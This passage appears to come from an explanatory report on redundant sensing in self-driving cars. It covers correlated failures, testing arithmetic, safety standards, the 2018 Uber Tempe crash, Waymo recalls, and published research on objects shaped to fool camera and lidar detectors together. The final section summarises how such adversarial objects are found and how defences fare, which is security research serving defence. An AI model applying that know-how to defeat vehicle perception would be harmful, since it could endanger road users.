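Developers can offset the extra alarms by making each channel's threshold stricter. If each channel then misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, an "either" rule still misses only 1 in a million, provided the failures are independent. With two channels, a car can therefore brake for fewer false alarms and still detect more obstacles than with one. If the failures had a correlation of 0.25, however, the pair would miss about 1 obstacle in 4,000, which is worse than a single channel with the original threshold.

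Steering decisions are harder to combine than braking decisions. If one channel plans to pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, averaging the two plans would steer the car into it. In 2024, Mobileye's researchers proposed Primary–Guardian–Fallback, in which a primary system proposes a path, a guardian checks whether it is safe, and the car follows a fallback system's path if the guardian rejects the first one. As with a majority vote, at least two of the three systems must fail together to put the car on an unsafe path, so the benefit again depends on how often their faults coincide.

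### Testing each channel separately

Weast measures reliability as the average time between failures. He puts the human rate at about one injury crash per 50,000 hours of driving. A system that crashed once per million hours would be 20 times better, but a fleet of a million such cars on the road would still have a crash every hour. He therefore aims for at least 10 million hours between sensing failures that could cause a crash.

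To show with 95% confidence that failures happen at most once every 10 million hours, cars would have to drive a total of about 30 million hours without one, by the same rule of thumb used for the computer-use agent's clicks. That is 900 million miles at 30 mph, and the count would restart if the software changed.

Weast argues that with two independent channels, each needs only 10,000 hours between failures. Multiplying the two hourly rates gives one joint failure in 100 million hours. Testing a channel to this standard takes about 30,000 hours without a failure, or 300 hours for each of 100 test cars, which is practical. His paper contains some arithmetic errors. He converts 10 million hours at 30 mph to 30 billion miles instead of 300 million, and he calls the combined system 10,000 times safer than a human driver when his figures give 2,000, but neither mistake changes the basic argument.

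The definition of a failure matters as much as the number of hours. Weast counts only failures that could make the car break a set of safe-driving rules, such as keeping enough distance to stop. Missing an object 50 metres from the road does not count, nor does losing sight of a car for one frame out of 60. This definition is sensible, but it makes the failure rate depend on the rules, the car's speed and the traffic around it.

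The length of each failure matters too. If each channel fails λ times per hour and each failure lasts d hours, joint failures occur about 2λ²d times per hour of driving. With λ at 1 in 10,000 and failures that last ten seconds, joint failures are about 18 billion hours apart. But if a damaged radar goes unnoticed for 100 hours, the same formula gives one joint failure every 500,000 hours, which is 20 times the target rate. A car with redundant channels therefore has to detect the loss of one promptly, even while it is driving well on the other.

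Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how many labelled images it would take to show that a car's perception was safer than a human driver. They used German road deaths, and the figures below are based on their most favourable assumptions. The labelling costs for the redundant systems use the lowest price they considered, about €0.78 an image.

| Perception system | Labelled images | Labelling cost |
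|---|---|---|
| One system, tested directly | 1.5 trillion | €1.16 trillion |
| Two systems, independent | 52 million | about €40 million |
| Two systems, correlation 0.01 | 37 billion | about €29 billion |

The correlation also has to be measured, and they show that proving it low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. In the earlier example, showing that each channel misses fewer than 1 obstacle in 10,000 takes about 30,000 obstacles without a miss. Showing directly that both together miss fewer than 1 in 100 million takes about 300 million without a joint miss. The separate tests need far fewer obstacles because combining their results assumes that the channels fail independently, which those tests can't show.

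Test cars could carry both channels and record every disagreement, which would reveal many misses without human labelling. Suppose that, among a million obstacles, 100 are detected only by the cameras and another 100 only by the radar–lidar channel. If the two channels' misses were independent, the expected number of obstacles missed by both would be about 0.01. But both channels might miss 50, and the record would be the same because neither channel detected those obstacles. Finding them requires another source, such as human labels, reports of near misses or a separate set of high-quality sensors.

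Testing each channel separately is still worthwhile because it can expose a weak channel with little effort and gives developers many more failures to learn from than joint misses would. Tests in sleet or with dirty sensor covers can also show whether the channels fail together in those conditions. But separate tests alone do not justify multiplying the two failure rates to estimate how often both channels fail at once.

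### What safety standards ask for

No major international safety standard for road vehicles requires lidar or a particular number of sensors. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, such as a broken sensor or a software fault. ISO 21448 covers equipment that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera in fog. A developer has to consider both, because two sensing channels that work as designed can still fail together in bad weather.

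ISO 26262 allows a developer to meet one strict safety requirement with two elements built to less strict requirements, if the two are sufficiently independent. The developer must analyse whether one cause could disable both elements, or whether a fault in one could spread to the other. A shared power supply or computer could therefore invalidate the claim of independence, even if the sensors have nothing else in common.

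Other standards, such as UL 4600 for autonomous products, require a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues give an example in which two detectors with different cameras each find 85% of objects. The proposed claim is that the two together miss only 2% of vehicles, and the evidence must include test results showing that their failures are independent. If their failures had a correlation of 0.5, they would together miss 8.6%. Bloomfield and colleagues add in a footnote that the rate depends on weather, time of day and speed, and they recommend using a worst-case figure where possible.

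Gottschalk and colleagues noted in 2021 that recent German legislation on automated driving referred to the sensing equipment but set no minimum performance for the software that interprets its data. A car with several excellent sensors and poor software could satisfy such a rule.

### What redundancy costs

*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) lists costs beyond the price of the sensors: wiring, packaging, calibration, maintenance, software support and validating the whole design. Mobileye's approach also requires two perception systems that can each support driving, which is more work than adding radar and lidar data to an existing one. But Mobileye can sell the camera channel separately for driver assistance, so some of that work serves two products.

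Ferreira and Fallahi modelled a driverless car to look for savings, rejecting any design that lost a required ability. Simply removing parts saved little, but moving sensors and combining functions saved more, and the best design cut lifetime costs by 5.55%. The car and its costs were invented, so this figure is not an estimate for any real vehicle. Their formula for combining sensors also leaves out common-cause failures, which they say designers must model separately.

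The hardware a car needs also depends on what the car has to do after a fault. If it must finish the journey, the remaining channel needs almost everything required for normal driving. If it only has to stop safely, that channel may need to detect the lane, the shoulder and nearby traffic for less than a minute. A cheaper second channel could be enough for that, as long as it still works in the conditions that disabled the first.

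## Uber in 2018 and Waymo in 2024: crashes of cars with several kinds of sensor

Detecting an obstacle helps only if the car then responds to it. In two crashes in Arizona, the cars had cameras, radar and lidar, but their software failed to respond properly. In March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, 5.6 seconds after its radar first detected her. In May 2024, a driverless Waymo car hit a utility pole in Phoenix, and Waymo traced the crash partly to a low "damage score" that its software gave such poles.

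### The last six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the first crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. At 9:58 p.m. the car was driving itself along a lit road, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk.

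| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch, otherwise along the left lane | None |
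| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency detected, braking held back for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds, gradual slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 39 | | | Operator turns the wheel |

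From 1.5 seconds onwards, the car slowed slightly for a right turn on its planned route, not in response to the pedestrian.

The sensors worked well. Radar and lidar detected the woman more than three seconds before she became visible in the recording from the car's forward camera, as different kinds of sensor are supposed to do. She became visible in the recording only about two seconds before impact. When radar detected her, the car was about 107 metres away and could have stopped in less than half that distance.

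### Why a new label erased her movement

Uber's software used an object's goal and tracking history to predict where the object would go. The goal depended on the object's label. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software gave an object labeled "bicycle" in a traffic lane the goal of moving along that lane with the traffic. The tracking history was the list of places where the sensors had already detected the object, which showed its speed and direction.

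When the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. Suppose a person is walking towards the car's lane at 1.4 metres a second, and the sensors measure her at 4.2, 3.5 and 2.8 metres from its edge, half a second apart. From all three positions, the software can predict that she will enter the lane in two seconds. If the label changes at the third measurement, the software can use only that position. It can't calculate her speed from one position, so it predicts that she will stay 2.8 metres outside the lane. Another measurement would let it calculate her speed, unless the label changed again.

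In Tempe, the system's classification of the woman changed several times in little more than a second. At the first change, the system also failed to use radar's estimate of her speed, because it treated the lidar detection 0.4 seconds later as a new object of unknown speed.

The goals caused a separate error. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had lasted long enough for the software to use some history again, but it predicted travel along the left lane because vehicles and bicycles usually travel that way there. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, so even with the correct label, the software could predict a crossing only if it kept that label long enough to measure their movement.

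A car needs labels for the objects it detects. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) explains that an emergency braking system may need to stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle, and that stopping for every object would make the car nearly unusable. But the car can keep a record of where an object has been without knowing what it is. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep this history when the label changes, and to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian.

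### One second of waiting

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed (a quantity engineers call jerk). It then followed a fixed procedure:

1. For one second, hold back the braking while the software checks the hazard and looks for another path, or until the operator takes over. Uber called this action suppression. It gave the operator no alert.
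2. If the hazard remains and braking within the two limits can still prevent a collision, brake up to those limits.
3. If it cannot, sound an alert and slow down gradually.

Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently, the same fault that Tesla drivers complained of. The NTSB accepts that a delay may be technically reasonable in a system still under development. The third step is harder to defend because it weakened the response in the most dangerous situations. A situation that called for braking at 6.9 would get nearly full braking, while one that called for 7.1 would get a one-second wait and perhaps only a gentle slowdown.

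Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software detected the emergency. Stopping in that distance required braking at about 8.4 metres per second squared, which was over Uber's limit but within the 9.0 that police tests showed the car could reach on that road. To show how much each rule mattered, the table gives calculated speeds at the point of impact if the car had started braking immediately.

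| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| None for one second, as happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with Uber's jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | about 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with a jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | about 23 mph |
| Full force at once | stops about 1.5 metres short |

The last row is a theoretical best case, since real brakes take a moment to build up force. The second row shows that removing the delay alone would have cut the impact speed by only about 4 mph, because the jerk limit made the brakes come on slowly. To stop within both limits, the car would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact, when the software was still predicting that a bicycle would travel along the next lane. The bad prediction therefore did more harm than the delay, although together they left almost no chance of a useful response.

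Uber later removed the delay, raised the jerk limit to 20 and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe, not prevent it. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. A car stops from 25 mph in less than a third of the distance it needs from 45 mph, so fewer situations count as emergencies. The result therefore does not show that the software could have worked without the delay at the original speed.

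The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's path and found that, with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling slightly above the 43 mph at which Volvo rated the system for pedestrians. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, supports the result. In that test, the same model of car either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

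### What a confirmation rule costs

A common way to filter false alarms is to act only if a detection persists, and action suppression was an extreme version of this. Suppose a car's detector processes 10 frames a second and the car brakes after three detections in a row. The third frame comes 0.2 seconds after the first. At 60 km/h (16.7 metres a second), the car travels 3.3 metres in that time.

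That is less than a car's length, but it can cause a collision. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 20 metres to stop from 60 km/h. If an obstacle is that far away when first detected, a car that brakes immediately stops just in time, but one that waits for the third frame hits it at about 25 km/h. After a full second's delay, the car would hit it at about 55 km/h.

The benefit of the three-frame rule depends on how long false detections last. If each frame has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false detection, independently of the others, a car that acts on single frames gets a false alarm about every 100 seconds. With the three-frame rule, it gets one about every 28,000 hours. But frames from one camera can fail together, as two sensing channels can in the same fog. A shadow or a road sign that causes a false detection in one frame will often cause another in the next. If 80%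 of false detections continue from each frame to the next, 64% of them last at least three frames, and the rule removes only about a third of the false alarms.

Real objects can also fail the test when their scores hover around the threshold. In this invented example, the threshold is 0.5.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
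| Above threshold | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

Four of the six scores are above the threshold, but never three in a row. By the sixth frame, the car has travelled 8.3 metres since the first detection and still has not braked. A detector that registers a real object in 90% of frames takes an average of 0.27 seconds from the first frame to satisfy the rule, while one that registers it in half the frames takes an average of 1.3 seconds, in which the car travels about 22 metres. The rule therefore delays braking most for objects that are hard to recognise, such as a person pushing a bicycle at night.

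Other rules make better use of the same frames. A rule that requires detections in three of the last five frames would act at frame 4, though it would raise about six times as many false alarms if errors were independent. Another rule, which engineers call hysteresis, uses two thresholds. A detection starts when the score rises above 0.5 and ends only when it falls below 0.4, so the dips to 0.48 and 0.47 do not interrupt it, and the car brakes at frame 3. Hysteresis can also make a label flicker less often, by changing it from "vehicle" to "bicycle" only if the new class leads by a clear margin. The system should still keep the tracking history when the label does change.

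Designers could also make the car respond more strongly as evidence of an obstacle accumulates. It might release the accelerator and prepare the brakes at the first frame, brake lightly at the second and brake hard at the third. A false alarm would then slow the car only slightly, and the car would start responding to a real obstacle at the first frame.

Simulations can estimate how much such delays raise the risk of a collision. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) ran 18,356 simulations of a driverless car crossing a junction through a stream of five other vehicles. In some runs, they altered the information that reached the car's control software. Delaying it by about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds multiplied the odds of a collision by 1.81, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.11 to 2.81. Deleting a real vehicle multiplied the odds by 5.20,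 and adding one that did not exist multiplied them by 2.23.

These figures support some caution about false alarms, since phantom vehicles caused collisions too. But they come from a single junction and a deliberately simple controller. They also understate the effect of each error when it occurs, because its probability was set at between 1% and 50%, so many of the runs counted had no error.

### The operator and the company

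The fallback in Tempe was the operator, whom Uber expected to notice hazards and take over without prompting. The car's only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again one second before it.

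The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. It also found that the pedestrian's unsafe crossing, possibly due to drug use, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing contributed to the crash.

But Uber relied for safety on a kind of attention that people are bad at sustaining. The NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at spotting an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times with the system driving. In autumn 2017, Uber went from two people in each car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom checked the recordings. When it did, it found 18 operators breaking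 the phone rules in under a year, so it knew about the problem.

Uber trained its operators to watch for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and operators said they met them routinely, yet the prediction software did not include such a crossing among the goals it could assign to a pedestrian. The company had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess these risks. Uber's share of the responsibility is larger than the phrase "probable cause" suggests, because an operator's lapse was predictable and the design had no safeguard against it.

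After the crash, Uber put two people in each car again, added a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also tested newer software on the crash, and the software labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The result is encouraging but weak evidence, since Uber ran the test itself and had changed the software with this crash in mind.

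### The pole in Phoenix

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car with no passengers was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix when it hit a wooden utility pole. The crash damaged the car but injured nobody. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which the company filed with NHTSA, lists four conditions that together could cause such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the surface the car could drive on.
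- The perception software gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example while pulling over.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car keep away.

The filing does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do. A car needs such an estimate because braking hard for a plastic bag can be more dangerous than driving over it. But a wrong estimate can cancel the benefit of accurate detection. If hitting an object would do 50 times as much harm as avoiding it, the car should steer away once the probability of hitting it exceeds about 2%. If the software wrongly estimates that hitting it would do half as much harm as avoiding it, the car will never steer away, even when the sensors leave no doubt that it is about to hit something. Waymo may calculate its score differently, but adding lidars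 cannot correct this type of error.

The map should have provided a second safeguard. Waymo's specifications called for a hard road edge near poles, which would have marked the space as off limits whatever the damage score. But the missing edge and the low score may not have been independent faults, because an alley with poles directly beside the driving surface and no kerb is unusual both for the people who make the map and for the software that scores objects.

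*The Waymo Utility Pole Crash*, a 2024 commentary on the Safe Autonomy blog, asks how a low damage score for utility poles could have passed peer review, simulation and road testing. It suggests that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that pulling over exposed the fault. Waymo's list of conditions supports this explanation. In most alleys, a correct map, a central path or a nearby parked car would have kept the vehicle away from the pole, so thousands of uneventful drives could have hidden the wrong score. It would have been much easier to check the score directly, using a test set of a few hundred poles, each labelled as something the car must never hit. That test could have revealed the error without a collision.

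Waymo recalled all 672 vehicles that were running the affected software and map. It updated how the software responds to poles and similar permanent objects, and added the missing road edges to the map. Because Waymo owned every car, it had finished by 6 June, 16 days after the crash. Shared software also carries a risk, since the same wrong score was present in all 672 cars at once.

### Other recalls

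An earlier Waymo recall involved a prediction error closer to the one in Tempe. In December 2023, one of its cars in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes the hazard as incorrect prediction of another vehicle's motion. A towed truck can move opposite to the way it faces, so its recent positions predict its path better than its appearance does.

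In May 2026, Waymo reported a fault in how its cars responded to a hazard they had detected. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane that it had detected as possibly impassable. Slowing is a reasonable first response to uncertain evidence, particularly where a sudden stop could cause a rear-end collision. But the car also needs a rule for when to stop completely, and must apply it while there is still enough dry road to brake.

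Six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on the same day, began instead when Waymo's cars did not recognise signs closing motorway ramps and drove past them into construction zones, according to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Radar is little help in reading signs, but the roadworks were planned, so an up-to-date list of closures could have kept the cars off those ramps even if every sensor had missed the signs.

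## Objects designed to fool camera and lidar together

An attacker can search for the mistakes a car's neural networks make, whereas rain and dirt affect its sensors without targeting those mistakes. This limits what we can prove by multiplying miss rates. Suppose two sensing channels together miss only 1 obstacle in 100 million, and a traffic cone could have a trillion slightly different shapes. If the same rate applies to those shapes, both channels miss 10,000 of them. An attacker needs to find only one of these and put it on the road, even though a car would almost never meet one by chance.

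Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, showed that a computer search can find shapes that hide an object from both sensors. They moved the surface of ordinary objects by a few centimetres, so that a cone looked slightly worn. The changes found by the search hid the cone from both sensors in every test scene, while random changes of about the same average size hid it in 8% of them.

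### The trials

The researchers tested the perception software of two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware.AI. In both, one network processes the camera images, another processes the lidar data, and hand-written rules combine their results. The researchers paired each of two camera networks with each of two lidar networks, for a total of four combinations.

For most tests, the researchers digitally added a cone, a bench or a child's toy car to 100 recorded road scenes, seven metres ahead of the car, which is roughly the braking distance at 25 mph. They counted a success only if both networks missed the object, so in those cases even a rule to brake when either network detected it would have failed.

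| Trial | Normal object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes, cone or bench | Detected in all | Missed in all |
| Recorded scenes, toy car | Detected in all | Missed in 91–97% |
| Real vehicle, lidar only, 75 cm cube | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Missed in 107 of 108 frames |
| Miniature road, camera and lidar, cone | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Missed at 18 of 20 positions |
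| Simulated drives at 30 km/h, cone | No collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

The physical trials are weaker evidence than they appear. The 108 frames all show one cube on one quiet road, and the lidar network came from an older version of Apollo. The miniature road was less than a sixth of real size, and the cone was the equivalent of about three metres from the sensors. Even if the 20 positions counted as independent tests, 18 misses would be compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 68% to 99%. The simulated drives repeated one scene with small variations, so they show that the result is repeatable but not that it would hold on other roads.

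A moving car gets many chances to detect an obstacle. At distances from 5 to 35 metres, both networks missed the altered cone about 96% of the time. If each frame were an independent chance, they would miss it in 20 frames in a row only 44% of the time. In the simulated drives, however, the misleading shape produced the same mistake each time, and both networks missed the cone in every frame.

### Attacking only the camera

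Many newer systems use one network to extract numerical features from the camera images and the lidar data, merge them, and detect objects from the result. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, attacked six models of this kind through the camera alone. When they digitally added a specially designed pattern to a vehicle, its average confidence score fell from 0.728 to 0.156, below the detection threshold of 0.3.

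The model missed the object even though the lidar data was still correct, because it merged that data with corrupted camera data. Suppose a model's score is 0.6 times the camera's evidence plus 0.4 times the lidar's, with a threshold of 0.5. If both give 0.9 for a car, the score is 0.9. If an attack cuts the camera's evidence to 0.1, the score falls to 0.42 and the model misses the car, although the lidar's evidence is still 0.9. With weights of 0.3 for the camera and 0.7 for the lidar, the score would have been 0.66 and the model would have detected the car. Real models have millions of weights, but a corrupted camera feature still changes every merged feature that gives it any weight.

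This can happen even when the camera adds little to normal performance. On a standard benchmark, one of the six models, BEVFusion-PKU, had a mean average precision (an accuracy score from 0 to 1) of 0.649 with lidar alone and 0.679 with both sensors. In a scene where the car was stopped at a traffic light, a pattern on the road cut the model's score from 0.824 to 0.353, which is probably lower than it would have scored there without the camera.

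But the same kind of attack, with a pattern on the road, changed the scores of four of the six models by less than 2%, because those models were sensitive mainly to the parts of the image that showed the objects themselves. Fusion also gave slight protection when the pattern was on the vehicle. The target's score fell by 79% on average, compared with 90% for a camera-only model.

Adding radar does not guarantee protection either. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested five camera-radar models by corrupting one sensor at a time in recorded data. Strong motion blur in the camera images cut the accuracy of the two object detectors among them by 25%, while deleting 70% of the radar points cut it by less than 3%. In one model that estimates distances, the same blur made the average error five times as large, while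 deleting the radar points raised it by less than 3%.

The 25% figure may understate the problem. Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera's images, and several kinds of strong blur produced almost exactly the same loss. This may be because the detectors missed nearly everything in the front view but still found objects with the other cameras.

These models seem to resist false radar data largely because they make little use of radar. They often use the camera to propose objects, then keep only the radar points that match them. That filters out false radar points, but it also discards true ones when the camera has missed the object.

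### Checking whether the sensors agree

A consistency check compares what each sensor detects and raises an alarm if the results conflict. It is a natural defence against an attack on one sensor, but if the attacker fools both, there is no conflict to detect.

| Situation | Camera detects | Lidar detects | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pattern hides a car from the camera | Nothing | Car | Conflict |
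| An altered cone stands in the lane | Nothing | Nothing | No conflict |
| An attacker fakes a car in both sensors' data | Car | Car | No conflict |
| A pedestrian crosses a dark road | Nothing | Pedestrian | Conflict |

Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, studied the third case. They inserted cars and pedestrians into 400 recorded scenes, matching their positions in the camera and lidar data, and the software detected 342 of them (85.5%). They call this the attack's success rate, which is generous, because they modelled the inserted objects on real ones and a good detector should find them. The experiment shows what would happen if an attacker deceived both sensors at the same place and time. It used no physical equipment and doesn't measure how likely an attacker is to achieve this.

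*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) notes that a related check, which compares radio messages from other vehicles with a car's own sensor data, can be passed by an attacker who falsifies both. The paper suggests hardware that checks a sensor's output for tampering, or sensors that an attacker would have to fool in different ways. The hardware would not stop the altered cone, because the sensors measure its shape correctly and the networks misinterpret the measurements.

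Cheng and colleagues point out that even when the check finds a conflict, the car may not know which sensor to trust. For both the hidden car and the pedestrian on the dark road, the table shows that the lidar detects something and the camera does not. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a study of false lidar objects created with mirrors, warns that a simple check could dismiss a real obstacle in low light because the camera had not confirmed it. If the car instead brakes for anything either sensor detects, an attacker can make it brake for nothing by fooling only one of them.

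### Measured defences and their costs

Cao and colleagues tried several defences against their altered objects. The best, a filter that smooths the input data, cut the attack's success rate on the cone from 100% to 66% without making the system miss normal cones. Retraining one camera network on examples that included altered objects left a success rate of 69% for the bench, and a more elaborate form of training left 95%. An attacker who knows about a filter can design around it, so the success rate against the filter may be higher than 66%.

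These tests measured whether the system still detected normal objects, but not how often a defence would make a car brake on a clear road. There is even less evidence on consistency checks. Zhou and colleagues recommend them based on their results but did not test them, and *Seeing is Deceiving* describes keeping false alarms acceptably low as an unsolved research problem.

Because attacks are rare, nearly all the alarms raised when the camera and lidar disagree could be false. If the two disagree for innocent reasons once an hour, and an attack occurs once in 100,000 hours of driving, even a check that catches every attack would raise about 100,000 false alarms for each real one. Slowing down until the sensors agree would be easier to justify than making an emergency stop at every alarm.

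Another possible defence is a simpler lidar rule that doesn't depend on a neural network, such as slowing for any solid cluster of points standing in the lane. The altered cone still reflects laser light, so such a rule might detect it. The rule would also react to harmless things such as spray or a drifting bag, and developers would have to measure how often.

### How serious is the threat?

It is fair to object that these attacks have had few physical trials. Cao and colleagues did not run the complete attack on a real car, because of the cost and the danger. Cheng and colleagues ran a physical test without a lidar present, combining new phone photographs of three pedestrians with old lidar data from a similar scene. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception of driverless cars and found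 that most targeted a single sensor. They list limited real-world testing among the field's main gaps.

*Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) reports that attacks using physical objects against lidar detectors transferred from simulation to the real world, and concludes that simulation can be an effective substitute for physical tests. This agrees with the result for Cao's cube, but both results are for lidar alone. The missing test is to drive a full-sized car with both camera and lidar toward the object at speed and see whether it brakes.

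Critics can also object that Cao and colleagues assumed the attacker has full knowledge of the networks, which is realistic for open-source software but much less so for a company's private system. The researchers reply that attackers could buy or rent a car and reverse engineer it. They also found that toy cars designed for one combination of camera and lidar networks fooled the other combinations about 75% of the time. But they used only two networks of each kind, so two-thirds of the possible transfers were between combinations that shared a network. The rate against an unrelated system could be much lower.

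Cao and colleagues tested older software, Apollo and Autoware, which combined the sensors' results with fixed rules. They did not test radar or networks that learn to merge sensor data, so their success rates can't be applied to today's robotaxis. But later work gives little reason to assume that newer designs are safe. Cheng and colleagues reduced the target's score in all six learned models, and Khan and colleagues describe a study by Zhu and colleagues in which objects interfered with camera, lidar and radar at once. *ATLAS* (2026), a set of tests built on driving data released by Waymo, lets developers compare how newer detectors, including ones that combine camera and lidar, perform when simulated attacks add or remove lidar points.

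All these results come from experiments, not from attacks on cars in ordinary traffic. Khan and colleagues mention 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and May 2024, but this count is not evidence of attacks. Someone who wants to cause a crash also has much simpler methods than designing a special cone. However, an attack of this kind could be hard to recognise. The 105 people in an online survey generally found the altered cone as innocent as a normal one. The car's records would show only that the software had missed an obstacle. An object that fools one car may also fool every car running the same software.

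Developers cannot estimate this risk from any amount of ordinary driving, because the rate of attacks depends on what people choose to do. But developers have complete knowledge of their own networks, which most attackers lack. Before releasing the software, they can run the same kind of search an attacker would, count how many objects go undetected by every sensor, and measure how much harder the search becomes after each repair.
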